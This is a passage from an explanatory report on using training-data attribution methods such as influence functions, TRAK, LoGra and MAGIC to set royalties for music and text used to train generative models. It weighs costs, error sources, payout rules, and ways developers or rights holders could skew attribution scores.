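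These results require the developer to record the training run in enough detail to repeat it. Training also has to be smooth, which means that a small change in the data leads to a small, regular change in the model. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, so removing one song can lead to a quite different model. One remedy is to begin attribution after the first few hundred training steps, but works then get no credit for their effect during those steps. Accuracy also declines as a larger share of the training data is removed, so MAGIC may be less reliable for a major label's whole catalogue than for a small catalogue.

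The biggest obstacle is that calculating influence on each output takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* reduces the computing needed by calculating influence on weighted combinations of outputs and estimating each output's scores from the results. With 50 of these calculations for 500 outputs, the best linear datamodeling scores with 1% of the data removed were 0.34 for the image classifier and 0.39 for the language model. With 100 calculations, they rose to 0.45 and 0.55.

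A collecting society might not need separate scores for each song. One calculation gives exact influence scores for any weighted sum of outputs, so it could cover all of a month's songs, weighted by revenue. Each rights holder's payment could then depend on total influence over the month. This would not work if the contract divided each song's revenue separately or set negative scores to zero song by song, because both rules need the individual scores. For a small model fine-tuned on licensed music, though, three to five training runs a month might be affordable.

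### Errors that build up during training

Lower-compute methods that follow the training run make approximations at each step. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for the main sources of error. They removed an example from a single training step, repeated the rest of the run, and compared the resulting change in loss with the method's estimate.

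One large error came from existing methods' assumption that each training step follows only the current gradient. Most modern models are trained with AdamW, which also uses earlier gradients and a different step size for each weight. The table shows the rank correlation between estimated and real effects before and after the researchers corrected for this. The learning rate sets the overall size of the steps.

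| Model | Highest learning rate: before → after | Lowest learning rate: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.08 → 0.21 | 0.72 → 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.02 → 0.09 | 0.53 → 0.79 |
| GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | 0.37 → 0.73 | 0.48 → 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 with one billion weights, fine-tuned | 0.16 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.67 |

The correction helped in every case, but the results still depended heavily on the learning rate. A linear approximation of the effect is less accurate when the steps are larger. The errors also accumulate, so estimates were worse for examples that the model saw early in training.

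Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the size of the error for each example without retraining. On the two digit models, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the real error. The formula estimates errors in the predicted change to the model's weights, not errors in royalties, but it could help an attributor identify the scores that need a warning.

### Agreement between methods

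Comparing several attribution methods would take much less computing than retraining, and agreement between methods that work in different ways would be some reason to trust them. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, activity inside the model, embeddings from other models, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models on each of five datasets and compared the methods' scores for 1,000 random documents in each case.

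Methods from different families mostly disagreed. Rankings from gradient methods had a negligible correlation with those from embedding methods. Methods within a family agreed more, but some of their full rankings still had little in common, including those from plain gradients and curvature-adjusted gradients.

The researchers suggest that methods with different full rankings may still agree on which of two documents matters more. To test this, they used one method's scores to predict the other's choice for random pairs. The predictions were consistently more than 75% accurate only within families, compared with 50% for guessing. The test is lenient because it fits a separate weight for each output, and the weight can be negative. A method that ranked every document in reverse order would therefore count as a perfect predictor, even though paying by its scores would give the most money to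 the works that the other method ranked lowest.

Nobody retrained the models in this study, so it can't show which family is closest to the truth. But the disagreement means that the choice of method could greatly change who gets paid. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. Parties to a licence should therefore agree on a method, and on how to test it, before they see the scores.

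### Small models as stand-ins

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) found in *Small-to-Large Generalization* that small models often respond to data in the same way as large ones, which could make testing a large model far cheaper. They trained language models of different sizes on ten training sets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four put together by automatic selection, and checked whether the sets that gave a large model a low loss did the same for a small one.

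Models with 57 million weights generally produced results close to those of the large model, which had 760 million, across six test sets, even on some tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. They were trained with 175 times less computing. Models with 40 million weights, trained with 370 times less computing, still followed the large model's results well on four of the test sets, but less reliably on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. Results for single SQuAD questions also matched less well than results for single items in some other tests.

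This is encouraging for royalties, but replacing the entire training set is a much bigger change than removing one catalogue. The researchers came closer to the royalty problem when they used TRAK scores from small image classifiers to predict the behaviour of a large one. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even when the small model was 1,000 times smaller. Both scores are low, and Khaddaj and colleagues blame this partly on current attribution methods and partly on random differences between training runs.

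Model size may also change which works matter. Dai and colleagues note that, in Grosse and colleagues' study, the influential passages for larger language models tended to share fewer words with the output. Attribution scores from a small music model might similarly be too high for songs that sound like the output, and too low for songs from which a model learns more general skills. Khaddaj and colleagues studied text and images, so someone would need to check how well their findings apply to music.

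### Testing a model that is too large to retrain

The computing needed to train a model grows roughly with its number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens. By that measure, a single training run for the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3 took about 60,000 times as much computing as one for the largest model in Sindlinger and colleagues' study. Today's leading models are far larger than that 2024 model. A linear datamodeling score based on 300 retrained models would require 300 such training runs, so no developer is likely to run the full test on a frontier model.

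A smaller test could still provide useful evidence. The developer, or preferably an independent tester with access to the same data, could train small models by the same procedure as the large one. Using at least two or three sizes would show whether the results change with model size. If the method's accuracy declines steadily as size increases, success on the smallest model would be weak evidence that the method works on the large model that earns the revenue.

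The tester should then hold out whole catalogues, since these are what the scheme pays for. They could choose 20 at random, including some small ones and some that overlap with others. The attributor would submit a prediction for each catalogue before the tester retrained the models without it. Otherwise, the attributor could adjust the damping, normalisation or cut-off until the scores fit the results.

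Catalogues that were never in the training data are also useful, mainly for checking similarity searches. An influence function can correctly give such a catalogue a high score, because the formula also estimates the effect of adding it to the training data. A high score alone therefore doesn't prove that the model trained on a work.

Each comparison needs several random seeds. Dai and colleagues used five sets of starting weights. Each retrained model had the same starting weights and data order as the model they compared it with, which probably removes some of the noise. If removing the data had no effect, all five comparisons would go in the predicted direction 1 time in 32. Five seeds are enough to detect a large, consistent effect but give only a rough estimate of its size.

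Testing 20 catalogues with five seeds would require 100 retrained models, plus five trained on the full dataset. Models in Dai and colleagues' study took about 21 GPU-hours each on average. At that rate, the total would be roughly 2,200 GPU-hours, or less than $9,000 at $4 an hour. A realistic music model would probably cost more, but expense is a weak reason for a scheme that expects to distribute millions of dollars to skip testing altogether.

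The attributor should publish the predicted and measured effect for every catalogue, with error bars that include the variation between random seeds. A single average correlation could hide that a method works well for pop but badly for folk music. Error bars would also let a songwriter who is paid 3% of the pool see whether the estimated share ranges from 2% to 4% or from 0% to 10%.

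## Turning scores into payments

The payout rule determines how much money a rights holder loses when an attribution score is wrong. If payments are proportional to the scores, every error changes the payments. If payments depend only on the order of the scores, many errors have no effect because they leave the order unchanged. A fixed fee does not depend on the scores, so errors in them do not affect it.

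### The main payout rules

Suppose three catalogues share $1,000. One attribution method scores them 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and another scores them 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. Both methods rank the catalogues in the same order. The table shows payments to the nearest dollar.

| Payout rule | Scores of 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | Scores of 0.98, 0.015, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pay for the top two | $500 / $500 / $0 | $500 / $500 / $0 |
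| Weighted by rank (1, ½, ⅓) | $545 / $273 / $182 | $545 / $273 / $182 |
| In proportion to score | $500 / $300 / $200 | $980 / $15 / $5 |
| Equal fixed fees | $333 / $333 / $333 | $333 / $333 / $333 |
| Half fixed fees, half in proportion to score | $417 / $317 / $267 | $657 / $174 / $169 |

With proportional shares, the second catalogue gets 20 times as much under one method as under the other. A test that checks only the order of the scores, such as the linear datamodeling score, can't show which amount is right.

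Rules based on order avoid this problem, but they can turn small differences in score into large differences in payment. If only the top two catalogues are paid, in equal shares, and the second and third score 0.251 and 0.249, a tiny error could move $500 from one to the other. Rank weighting pays first place twice as much as second place even when their scores are almost identical.

In the table, making half the pay fixed and half proportional halves the difference between the two methods, but it also halves the extra reward for a catalogue that really did contribute more. Both forms of pay exist in text licensing. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists OpenAI's deal with News Corp at more than $250 million over five years. It also lists OpenAI's deal with the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith, which combines a fixed sum of at least $16 million a year with a variable part.

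The payment scheme also needs a rule for negative scores. Suppose a catalogue contributes nothing, but random errors give it a score of +2 on one song and −2 on another. If the attributor adds up the scores first, the catalogue correctly gets nothing. If the attributor sets negative scores to zero song by song, the catalogue has a total score of 2 and receives money that should go to others. Adding up a whole month's scores before setting negative totals to zero would avoid most of this error.

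### A royalty pool for generated songs

In *Computational Copyright*, Deng and colleagues propose a royalty model based on YouTube's. A generated song takes the place of the uploaded video, and the training works that influenced it take the place of the music in the soundtrack. The platform puts its income from subscriptions, advertising and licences into a pool. It then multiplies each training work's contribution to a generated song by how much people used the song. If plays measure use, the calculation is

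payment to a work = pool × (sum over songs of the work's share × the song's plays) / total plays

Suppose the pool holds $1,000, and users play a hit 900 times and a flop 100 times. A training work with a 10% share of the hit and a 50% share of the flop gets credit for 90 + 50 = 140 of the 1,000 plays, so its owner receives $140.

To see whether attribution could supply these shares, Deng and colleagues tested it on two models that generate music as written notes. They trained one on 5,000 excerpts from mostly classical piano performances. They fine-tuned the other, which has 124 million weights, on 28,000 sequences of melody and chords that users had transcribed from pop songs. LoGra's linear datamodeling score was 0.35 for piano and 0.41 for pop, compared with 0.30 and 0.37 for TRAK. The researchers conclude that a royalty based on attribution is feasible, but these results don't test the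 sizes of the payments.

Their case against paying for resemblance is stronger. On the pop data, none of three similarity measures had a correlation above 0.07 with the results of retraining. They also asked 15 students to rate how alike pairs of generated and training pieces sounded. Pieces with the highest attribution scores tended to sound most like the output, but those with the most negative scores also sounded more like it than pieces in the middle. A royalty for resemblance could therefore pay for works that made the song less likely. It could also miss works that made the song more likely. When the researchers removed pieces that had high scores but little resemblance to a generated song and then retrained, the song became less likely than when they removed random pieces.

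Deng and colleagues used LoGra's scores to simulate royalties for 500 generated pieces under three payout rules. The table shows the share of royalties that went to the best-paid 1% of the 28,000 training sequences.

| Sequences paid per generated piece | Equal pay | In proportion to score | Weighted by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| 10 | 13.0% | 14.7% | 22.7% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 5.1% | 13.7% |
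| 500 | 2.6% | 3.2% | 10.8% |

The number of sequences paid per piece made more difference than the choice between equal and proportional pay, largely because paying only one sequence per piece limits 500 pieces to at most 500 of the 28,000 sequences. The 59.6% figure implies that about 480 different sequences came first at least once, so no small group dominated the top scores.

Rank weighting concentrated the royalties more than weighting by LoGra's own scores did. When 500 sequences share a piece's royalties, rank weighting always gives the top-ranked sequence about 15% of them, however small its lead in score.

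Deng and colleagues suggest that platforms could use these settings to increase or reduce income inequality. Equality is a poor test of a payout rule, though, because paying the same amount for each of the 28,000 sequences would be perfectly equal and require no attribution. The simulation also treats each sequence as a separate payee, whereas a real publisher might own thousands.

### Errors of scale

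Paying in proportion to scores cancels a scaling error only if the error is the same for every payee. Suppose three catalogues should receive $500, $300 and $200 from a $1,000 pool, but the method triples the third one's score. The payments become $357, $214 and $429, so the catalogue that contributed least receives the most money.

Influence functions have an error of this kind. They tend to underestimate the effect of removing an example, because the formula leaves that example's own curvature in place, as it did with the numbers 2, 4 and 9. For simple models, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct this with

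rescaled influence = ordinary influence / (1 − h)

where h, the example's leverage, is roughly the part of the relevant curvature that the example itself supplies. For the number 9, h is ⅓, so the predicted change of −1.33 in the mean becomes −2, the true change.

In that example, every number has the same leverage, so the error would cancel in proportional shares. Leverage varies more in music. Suppose a conventional pop song has a leverage of 0.01 and a yodelling song has a leverage of 0.5, and removing either would have an effect of 10. The ordinary formula gives them scores of 9.9 and 5, so the pop song gets 66% of the money instead of half. Uncorrected influence functions may therefore underpay unusual music.

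Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on five sets of images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the examples. The rescaled estimates were nearly always close to the measured effects, while the ordinary ones were typically too small. But the tests used logistic regression, which is far simpler than a music generator. Adding up rescaled scores for a catalogue also ignores overlap between its songs, which could be large when they are all by one artist.

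Common tests of attribution would miss errors of scale. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, point out that ordinary correlation and rank correlation both ignore scale. They recommend a measure called R², which compares the predicted and measured sizes directly:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the true values and their mean)

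Suppose three catalogues' true shares are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and an attribution method estimates them as 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. The rank correlation is a perfect 1 and the ordinary correlation is 0.95, but R² is about −6.5. Paying everyone equally would give an R² of exactly 0, so payments based on these scores would be much less accurate than payments made without attribution. Geertsema and Geertsema found negative R² values for influence functions, but they changed training labels instead of removing examples. Their results are therefore weak evidence about royalties, though R² is well suited to judging them.

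### A royalty rate that depends on accuracy

Zhang and colleagues ask how much of a creator's pay should depend on an imperfect score. In their model, a platform offers each creator a contract of the form

payment = fixed fee + royalty rate × measured score × platform revenue

The creator dislikes uncertain income, so the model subtracts a penalty from the average payment. The penalty is half the creator's risk aversion times the variance of the payment. Variance measures how much the payment fluctuates, as the average squared distance from its mean.

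The model's central quantity is informativeness, which measures how closely a catalogue's scores track its true contribution:

informativeness = covariance of measured score and true contribution / variance of measured score

This is the slope of true contribution on measured score. If a score 10 points higher usually goes with a true contribution 2 points higher, informativeness is 0.2. When the errors are random and unrelated to the true contribution, informativeness depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the true contribution divided by the variance of the errors:

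informativeness = signal-to-noise ratio / (1 + signal-to-noise ratio)

benchmark royalty rate = informativeness / risk aversion, limited to between 0 and 1

The table applies these formulas to a creator with a risk aversion of 2, the value Zhang and colleagues use in most of their calculations. Scores in the model are deviations from their average, so the royalty adds to the fixed fee when a score is above average and reduces the payment when it is below. The last column shows how much pay changes when the revenue attributed to the catalogue is $10,000 above average.

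| Signal-to-noise ratio | Informativeness | Royalty rate | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 2.4% | $238 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 4.5% | $455 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% | $2,500 |
| No errors | 1 | 50% | $5,000 |

Even perfect attribution gives a rate of only 50%, because a catalogue's true contribution also fluctuates and the creator dislikes that too.

The risk aversion of 2 is hard to interpret because it depends on the currency unit. In the penalty on uncertain income, it is measured per dollar, so counting payments in cents would divide it by 100. The benchmark formula would then give the same creator a rate 100 times higher, up to the limit of 1. The formula is useful for showing how the rate should change with accuracy, but the 2.4% rate is not suitable for use in a contract.

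### Tests on 22 catalogues and 100 artists

To measure informativeness, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the open generator Stable Audio Open on 475 tracks by 22 artists, then repeated this 22 times, leaving out one artist each time. They defined the true contribution of an artist's catalogue to a generated clip as the rise in the clip's loss when the catalogue was left out. For each of 200 clips, they compared these contributions with EK-FAC and D-TRAK scores, summed over each artist's tracks.

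| Result | EK-FAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with retraining, across catalogues | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Ordinary correlation with retraining, across catalogues | 0.188 | 0.177 |
| Median scale of scores relative to true contributions | 7,966 | 5.25 |
| Catalogues whose scores moved in the wrong direction | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Catalogues with a signal-to-noise ratio above 0.1 | 11 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
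| Catalogues with a signal-to-noise ratio above 1 | 0 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

At most one catalogue cleared the "royalty threshold", apparently a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1. It was a classical artist's catalogue of 31 tracks, and it qualified only under D-TRAK. Under EK-FAC, the scores for what seems to be the same catalogue moved in the wrong direction. With a risk aversion of 2, no catalogue qualified under either method. The benchmark rate rises gradually with accuracy, however, and does not jump at the threshold.

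The researchers describe EK-FAC and D-TRAK as equivalent in rank because the two had almost the same rank correlation with retraining. But both correlations were close to zero, and two methods can be equally bad at ranking catalogues without ranking them alike. The difference in scale is clearer, since the medians differed by a factor of about 1,500. That difference would be disastrous in a contract that paid a set sum per unit of score. Paying proportional shares wouldn't fully cancel it, because the wrong signs show that the relationship between scores and true contributions varied between catalogues.

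Before calculating the signal-to-noise ratios, Zhang and colleagues divided each catalogue's scores by that catalogue's scale factor. This makes informativeness equal to the square of the ordinary correlation between a catalogue's scores and the retraining results. A ratio of 0.05, roughly the median in the experiment, corresponds to a correlation of 0.22, and a ratio of 1 to a correlation of 0.71. The correction favours the methods because it uses retraining results that a commercial attributor wouldn't have. It also reverses scores that move in the wrong direction, which makes them look informative.

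The researchers estimate that current scores achieve about 10% of the benefit that perfect attribution would bring under their benchmark. They put the current signal-to-noise ratio at around 1 for the median catalogue, and it would have to be 25 to 40 times higher to achieve half of that benefit. Since the ratio compares variances, the typical error would have to become five or six times smaller.

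A second test used the same type of model as Deng and colleagues, with written music by 100 artists from the same pop collection. The researchers generated 500 pieces and tested LoGra and TRAK. LoGra did clearly better, but no artist reached the threshold under either method. Signal-to-noise ratios were about a tenth of the required level, and the two methods' scores differed in scale by a factor of about ten trillion.

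Deng and colleagues were more optimistic about nearly the same set-up because they asked an easier question, which was whether scores could rank random subsets of the training data for each output. Zhang and colleagues tested whether one artist's scores correlated with that artist's real effect. Even if LoGra's 0.41 were an ordinary correlation for a single catalogue, the benchmark rate would be only about 8%.

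### What the tests leave out

The results may be too pessimistic about monthly payments. The model concerns a catalogue's contribution over a billing period, but the experiments measured how informative the scores were from one output to the next. Suppose a catalogue contributes 1 unit to each song on average, and each score has a random error of about 10, ten times the contribution. Over 10,000 songs, the contribution adds up to 10,000, while independent errors add up to only about 1,000, or 10% of the contribution. Errors that always favour the same catalogue would not cancel out, so a better test would compare each catalogue's total score over thousands of songs with its total effect.

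The retraining results were also noisy. Zhang and colleagues trained each of the 23 audio models only once, so differences between training runs make the attribution methods look worse. They report that leaving out a catalogue raised the loss in 97.6% of cases, and take this as a sign that the comparison works. But the full model had generated the clips, and a model usually assigns its own output a higher probability than another model would. A second model trained on all 22 catalogues would have shown how much of the rise was unrelated to the missing catalogue.

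The researchers also tested only four methods, which is too few to support their claim that the shortfall applies to current methods broadly. They didn't test exact methods such as *MAGIC*, which follow every training step of one particular model. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports a linear datamodeling score of 0.96 for this approach on a model with 86 million weights. But the result depended on the training settings. When one smoothing setting was zero, the calculation produced unusable scores, and when it was too high, the model no longer learned arithmetic.

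A commercial music model would probably make attribution harder for individual artists. In the audio experiment, the average catalogue had about 22 tracks, or 4.5% of the fine-tuning data. In a training set of a million songs, 22 tracks would make up about 0.002%, and a catalogue would need 45,000 songs to reach 4.5%. The experiment is therefore better evidence about paying a large label than about paying a single musician. Within the experiment, larger catalogues also had more variable effects, which makes them easier to measure.

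In other ways, the test may have been too hard. Stable Audio Open had already learned from other recordings before fine-tuning, and what it learned could replace much of what a missing artist contributed. A company that trained a model only on licensed music might see larger effects. A platform could check this by running the test on smaller versions of its own model, since Khaddaj and colleagues found that small models often respond to data much as large ones do.

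### Reasons to pay a royalty at all

In Zhang and colleagues' basic model, a platform that maximizes its profit pays only a fixed fee, however accurate the scores are. Suppose a songwriter would accept a guaranteed $1,000 a month. If part of her pay fluctuates, she might want an average of $1,050 to make up for the risk. The platform would gain nothing from paying the extra $50, because it has already licensed her music and her contribution is the same under either contract.

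The benchmark rate comes from a different goal, which rewards contracts in which pay rises and falls with true contribution and subtracts a penalty for risk. The researchers say this is appropriate when a platform, auditor or regulator values that link for its own sake. Many musicians probably value it too. The experiments show that current scores provide little of the link between pay and contribution that would justify a royalty. They can't prove that a fixed fee is best, because the model assumes the value of fairness instead of deriving it.

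In an extension of the model, royalties can encourage creators to make more useful music, which is a practical reason for having them. In an example with three creators, the best rate for encouraging effort was about 98%, compared with at most 38% under the benchmark. This argument applies only to future work, since royalties can't change the effort that went into a song from 1995. It also assumes the scores are correct on average.

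Fixed fees have a fairness problem of their own. In the basic model, the fee equals what the creator could earn without licensing to the platform. If competition from generated music cuts a songwriter's other income from $1,000 to $600, her fee falls to $600 too, even though her songs are as useful to the model as before. A major label could bargain for more, but an individual songwriter might not be able to. If there is only one platform, it keeps the gain from better attribution. Creators benefit when platforms compete, because the winner has to match what the next-best platform could offer.

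Developers may also prefer royalties for reasons unrelated to attribution. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a flat price suits rich technology companies, while a royalty suits buyers who are short of cash or unsure how much their model will earn. Instead of a flat fee or a royalty for each output, a start-up could pay rights holders 20% of its revenue, divided by shares agreed in advance. Creators would then earn more as the company grew, and errors in attribution scores wouldn't affect their payments.

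A platform could also pay a flat fee for global influence and use attribution scores only for the rest. However, the proportions Han and colleagues measured can't be used to set the two amounts, because the researchers first put the scores for every output on the same scale, which removed information about the scores' size. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) urges caution in using scores to allocate compensation and recommends considering them alongside independent evidence.

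### Smoothing the scores

A royalty contract also gives creators a reason to make their scores look steadier than they are. Suppose a creator reports her own scores, and the true ones for three months are 2, 5 and 8. If revenue is constant and she reports 5 every month, she receives the same total in equal monthly payments. Her fixed fee includes extra money for accepting an uncertain income, so she keeps it without taking the risk.

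Zhang and colleagues prove that no contract of the form they study can both pay a royalty and prevent this kind of manipulation. Other kinds are easier to deal with. Adding random errors to the scores only makes the creator's income less certain, so she has no reason to do it. Raising every score would increase her income, but monitoring can discourage it.

Smoothing matters little while attribution is poor. When revenue is constant, the most a creator can gain from smoothing is the loss from imperfect attribution multiplied by the square of the signal-to-noise ratio. That is 0.25% of the loss at a ratio of 0.05 and 100% at a ratio of 1, so the incentive to smooth grows as the scores improve.

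A statistical test can detect smoothing by comparing the spread of reported scores with the spread measured when the contract began. The researchers calculate that it would catch a reduction of 30% or more at least 95% of the time after 50 billing periods, which is more than four years of monthly payments. Their simpler solution is for the platform to calculate the scores itself, supervised by an outside auditor or collecting society. That removes the creator's chance to alter the reports, but it gives the developer more control over the scores that determine what it owes.

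## How developers and rights holders can shift the scores

A developer can influence attribution scores even if someone else calculates them, because it decides how to train the model being analysed. Rights holders can influence the scores through the works they supply. Neither has to break a rule, and either might make some of the same choices for reasons unrelated to the scores.

### How further training can cut royalties

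A developer's training data may include works it doesn't have to pay for, such as its own recordings or music that is out of copyright. If the attributor ranks these works alongside licensed ones, the developer saves money whenever a free work takes a licensed work's place in the ranking.

Keating and colleagues, at Dartmouth College, tested whether a developer could bring this about with ordinary training methods. They trained a language model with about 11 million weights, which writes one character at a time, on 20 popular books from the online library Project Gutenberg. They treated 15 books as earning money for their authors and five as free, and repeated the experiment with five different splits.

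The model then continued 200 excerpts, ten from each book. At five points in each continuation, an attributor scored every training passage, and each of the 1,000 highest-scoring passages earned an equal share of the payment. Deng and colleagues had simulated the same kind of equal-split rule for music. The attributor had authentic copies of the books and the exact model that wrote the text. The developer didn't know which attribution method the attributor would use and never saw a score.

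The table shows what happened when the developer trained the model further on the authors' books, with and without making it unlearn the free ones.

| Further training | Accuracy on authors' unseen text | Style judge's accuracy | Authors' share of $1, TRAK | Authors' share of $1, LoGra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 67.4% | 72¢ | 72¢ |
| Authors' books only | 60.5% | 82.4% | 65¢ | 67¢ |
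| With weak unlearning of free books | 58.0% | 79.2% | 47¢ | 61¢ |
| With strong unlearning of free books | 48.4% | 82.1% | 26¢ | 60¢ |

Some authors lost far more than average. In the strongest setting, the worst-affected author's share fell from 13 cents to 1 under TRAK, and from 11 to 6 under LoGra. In a separate test, the researchers trained a model on the scripts of *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*, then targeted *Star Wars*. The model still wrote about Luke and the Death Star, but George Lucas's share fell from 45 cents to 10 under TRAK, which credited most of the text to Shakespeare.

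### Why well-learned works score low

According to the researchers, a gradient-based score depends partly on the length of a training example's gradient, and the gradient is short when the model already predicts the example well. Further training on the authors' books shortens the gradients of passages from those books. Unlearning the free books makes their passages harder to predict, which lengthens their gradients.

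The model with one weight, fitted to the numbers 2, 4 and 9, behaves the same way. Its weight is 5, and the gradients for the three numbers are 3, 1 and −4. If the developer trains it further on 9 alone until the weight reaches 8, the gradients become 6, 4 and −1. The gradient for 9 is now the shortest, although the weight has moved much closer to 9.

If the developer had left 9 out of both stages, the weight would have been 3. So the real effect of 9 on the weight has grown from 2 to 5, while the influence function's estimate has shrunk from 1.33 to 0.33. The formula fails because it assumes that the average gradient is zero, which stops being true once the developer trains further on part of the data.

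LoGra's scores moved much less than TRAK's. Unlearning lengthens the free books' gradients, but it may also raise the curvature that LoGra calculates in those directions, which would partly cancel the effect of the longer gradients on LoGra's scores.

### How much the Dartmouth study proves

The evidence that the model kept its value is mixed. The style judge, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, read each continuation and chose the book it most resembled from the list of 20. The judge's accuracy rose, but a character's name could reveal the answer. The model also became worse at predicting unseen passages by the same authors, even without any unlearning. Keating and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted, learning the training passages too closely to do well on new ones. Memorised passages would be easy for the judge to recognise and would have short gradients, so overfitting may explain much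 of the result.

The researchers didn't retrain the model without each author's books, so they can't rule out that some of the fall in pay reflects a real fall in what the books contributed to the final model.

The experiment also used a small model. The pop model in Deng and colleagues' study has about 11 times as many weights, and commercial models are even larger. The results have no error bars and cover only English books and two attribution methods. The paper's title calls attribution-based compensation incompatible with developers' incentives, but the researchers say they don't claim that every such scheme fails.

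A developer would also have to weigh the savings against the damage to its model. Suppose a service sets aside 20% of its revenue to pay for training works, and keeps the share that the attributor assigns to works that are free to use. For every $100 of revenue, the strongest setting would save the service $9.20 under TRAK and $2.40 under LoGra. The service might well lose more than that in sales if its model's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points.

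Further training on the authors' books alone would save the developer only $1.40 or $1.00. But a developer might do this to improve its model, and nobody could easily prove that it meant to reduce royalties. If the result holds for larger models, this smaller saving is probably more relevant to a real licence.

### Choosing between models that behave alike

A developer might also want to favour one rights holder, such as a label it owns. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, tested this kind of manipulation on logistic regression models that classify photographs. The manipulator could change only the model's weights, not the training data or the influence calculation. It searched for weights close to those from honest training that would give a chosen training image a higher score than the others.

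The researchers tried this with 50 randomly chosen images from each of three datasets. Depending on the dataset, they moved 64% to 88% of the images to first place while losing no more than three percentage points of accuracy. With no limit on lost accuracy, they succeeded for 85% to 94%. Simply giving the chosen image more weight in training never moved it to first place.

Yadav and colleagues suggest that influence scores can be manipulated because models can behave very similarly while depending on different training examples. For example, multiplying every weight in a logistic regression by the same positive number changes the influence scores but not the predicted classes. A listener therefore couldn't detect this kind of manipulation by checking whether a music model still sounded the same.

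The method has limits. Images that started near the top or bottom of the ranking were the easiest to move, and the researchers proved that in some datasets certain examples can't reach the top under any logistic regression model. They also knew exactly how the influence scores were calculated, and their models were far simpler than a music generator.

But a commercial developer might not need such a search. If it trained ten versions of its model with different random seeds and two sounded equally good, it could release the one with the lower royalty bill.

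### Altering works to raise their scores

Rights holders want higher scores for their own works, but they usually can't see the model's weights. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024; not the group that proposed the Shapley royalty) studied how rights holders could raise their scores without that access. The researchers assumed that the developer regularly retrains its model on mostly the same data, so a contributor can learn from one version before submitting works for the next. The contributor makes only small changes to real works, because a developer could easily filter out obvious fakes.

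A contributor can try to raise its works' attribution scores in two ways. It can train imitation models on similar data and adjust its works until they score higher on those models. It can also use only the public model's answers and change its works so that the model predicts them badly. The second method exploits the large gradients that unusual examples tend to have.

For each test example, the researchers assigned equal payment to the 100 highest-scoring training examples. In the image experiments below, the contributor supplied 100 of about 11,000 training images. In the text experiment, it supplied 20 of 6,274 passages.

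| Training data and model | Attribution method | Share of pay before | After, with imitation models | After, with public answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, logistic regression | Influence function | 0.98% | 4.77% | 6.31% |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | TRAK | 1.12% | 4.67% | 6.68% |
| Photographs, neural network | TRAK | 0.95% | 2.13% | 1.76% |
| Shakespeare, small language model | TRAK | 0.35% | Not tested | 0.92% |

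Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on the share for digits but raised it to 1.25% for photographs. A larger training set didn't necessarily make manipulation harder. In a training set of 60,000 photographs, the contributor used the imitation models to raise the share of 100 images from 0.09% to 1.81%.

The text experiment most closely resembles paying royalties on generated works. After the changes, the contributor's passages filled more of the paid places for 39% of the test examples and fewer for 15%. But the method replaced 15 characters in a passage, which a proofreader would probably notice, whereas the changes to the images were barely visible.

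More accurate attribution might not solve this problem. Altering a work may increase its real effect on the model without making the model more useful, because training has to adjust the weights more to fit the altered version. A royalty based on the leave-one-out effect could then reward the alteration even if the attributor measured that effect perfectly.

There is less evidence for music. *Investigating Domain-Specific Attacks on Data Attribution* (2026), a student project, reports that simple strategies based on chords, motifs and arpeggios can shift attribution scores for written music. Its abstract gives no figures, so it is unclear how much such changes could affect payments.

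### Gaming a jointly trained model

Record labels could also use federated learning to train a model together without handing over their recordings. Each label trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends only the resulting weight changes to a central server. The server combines the changes and estimates how much each label contributed.

*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested this on image classifiers trained by ten participants. One dishonest participant added a small batch of synthetic images from categories that were scarce in its own data. It adjusted the images so that its changes to the model's weights pointed in the same direction as the group's overall progress.

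The server scored participants with a version of the Shapley value. Across nine combinations of dataset and network, the dishonest participant started in last place and finished between second and seventh. In its best result, it finished second and its share of the credit rose from 5.5% to 16.8%. Participants that already ranked highly gained little.

The final model's accuracy fell by at most 4.4 percentage points, and in one case it rose by seven points. The increase suggests the synthetic images may have been useful, in which case some of the extra credit was deserved. Gaming the scores is hard to distinguish from supplying data that the group lacks.

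Gao and colleagues also tried a standard defence that discards changes unlike those from other participants. It caught the dishonest participant in at most 2% of training rounds, compared with the 10% expected from picking a participant at random.

### Registering the same song twice

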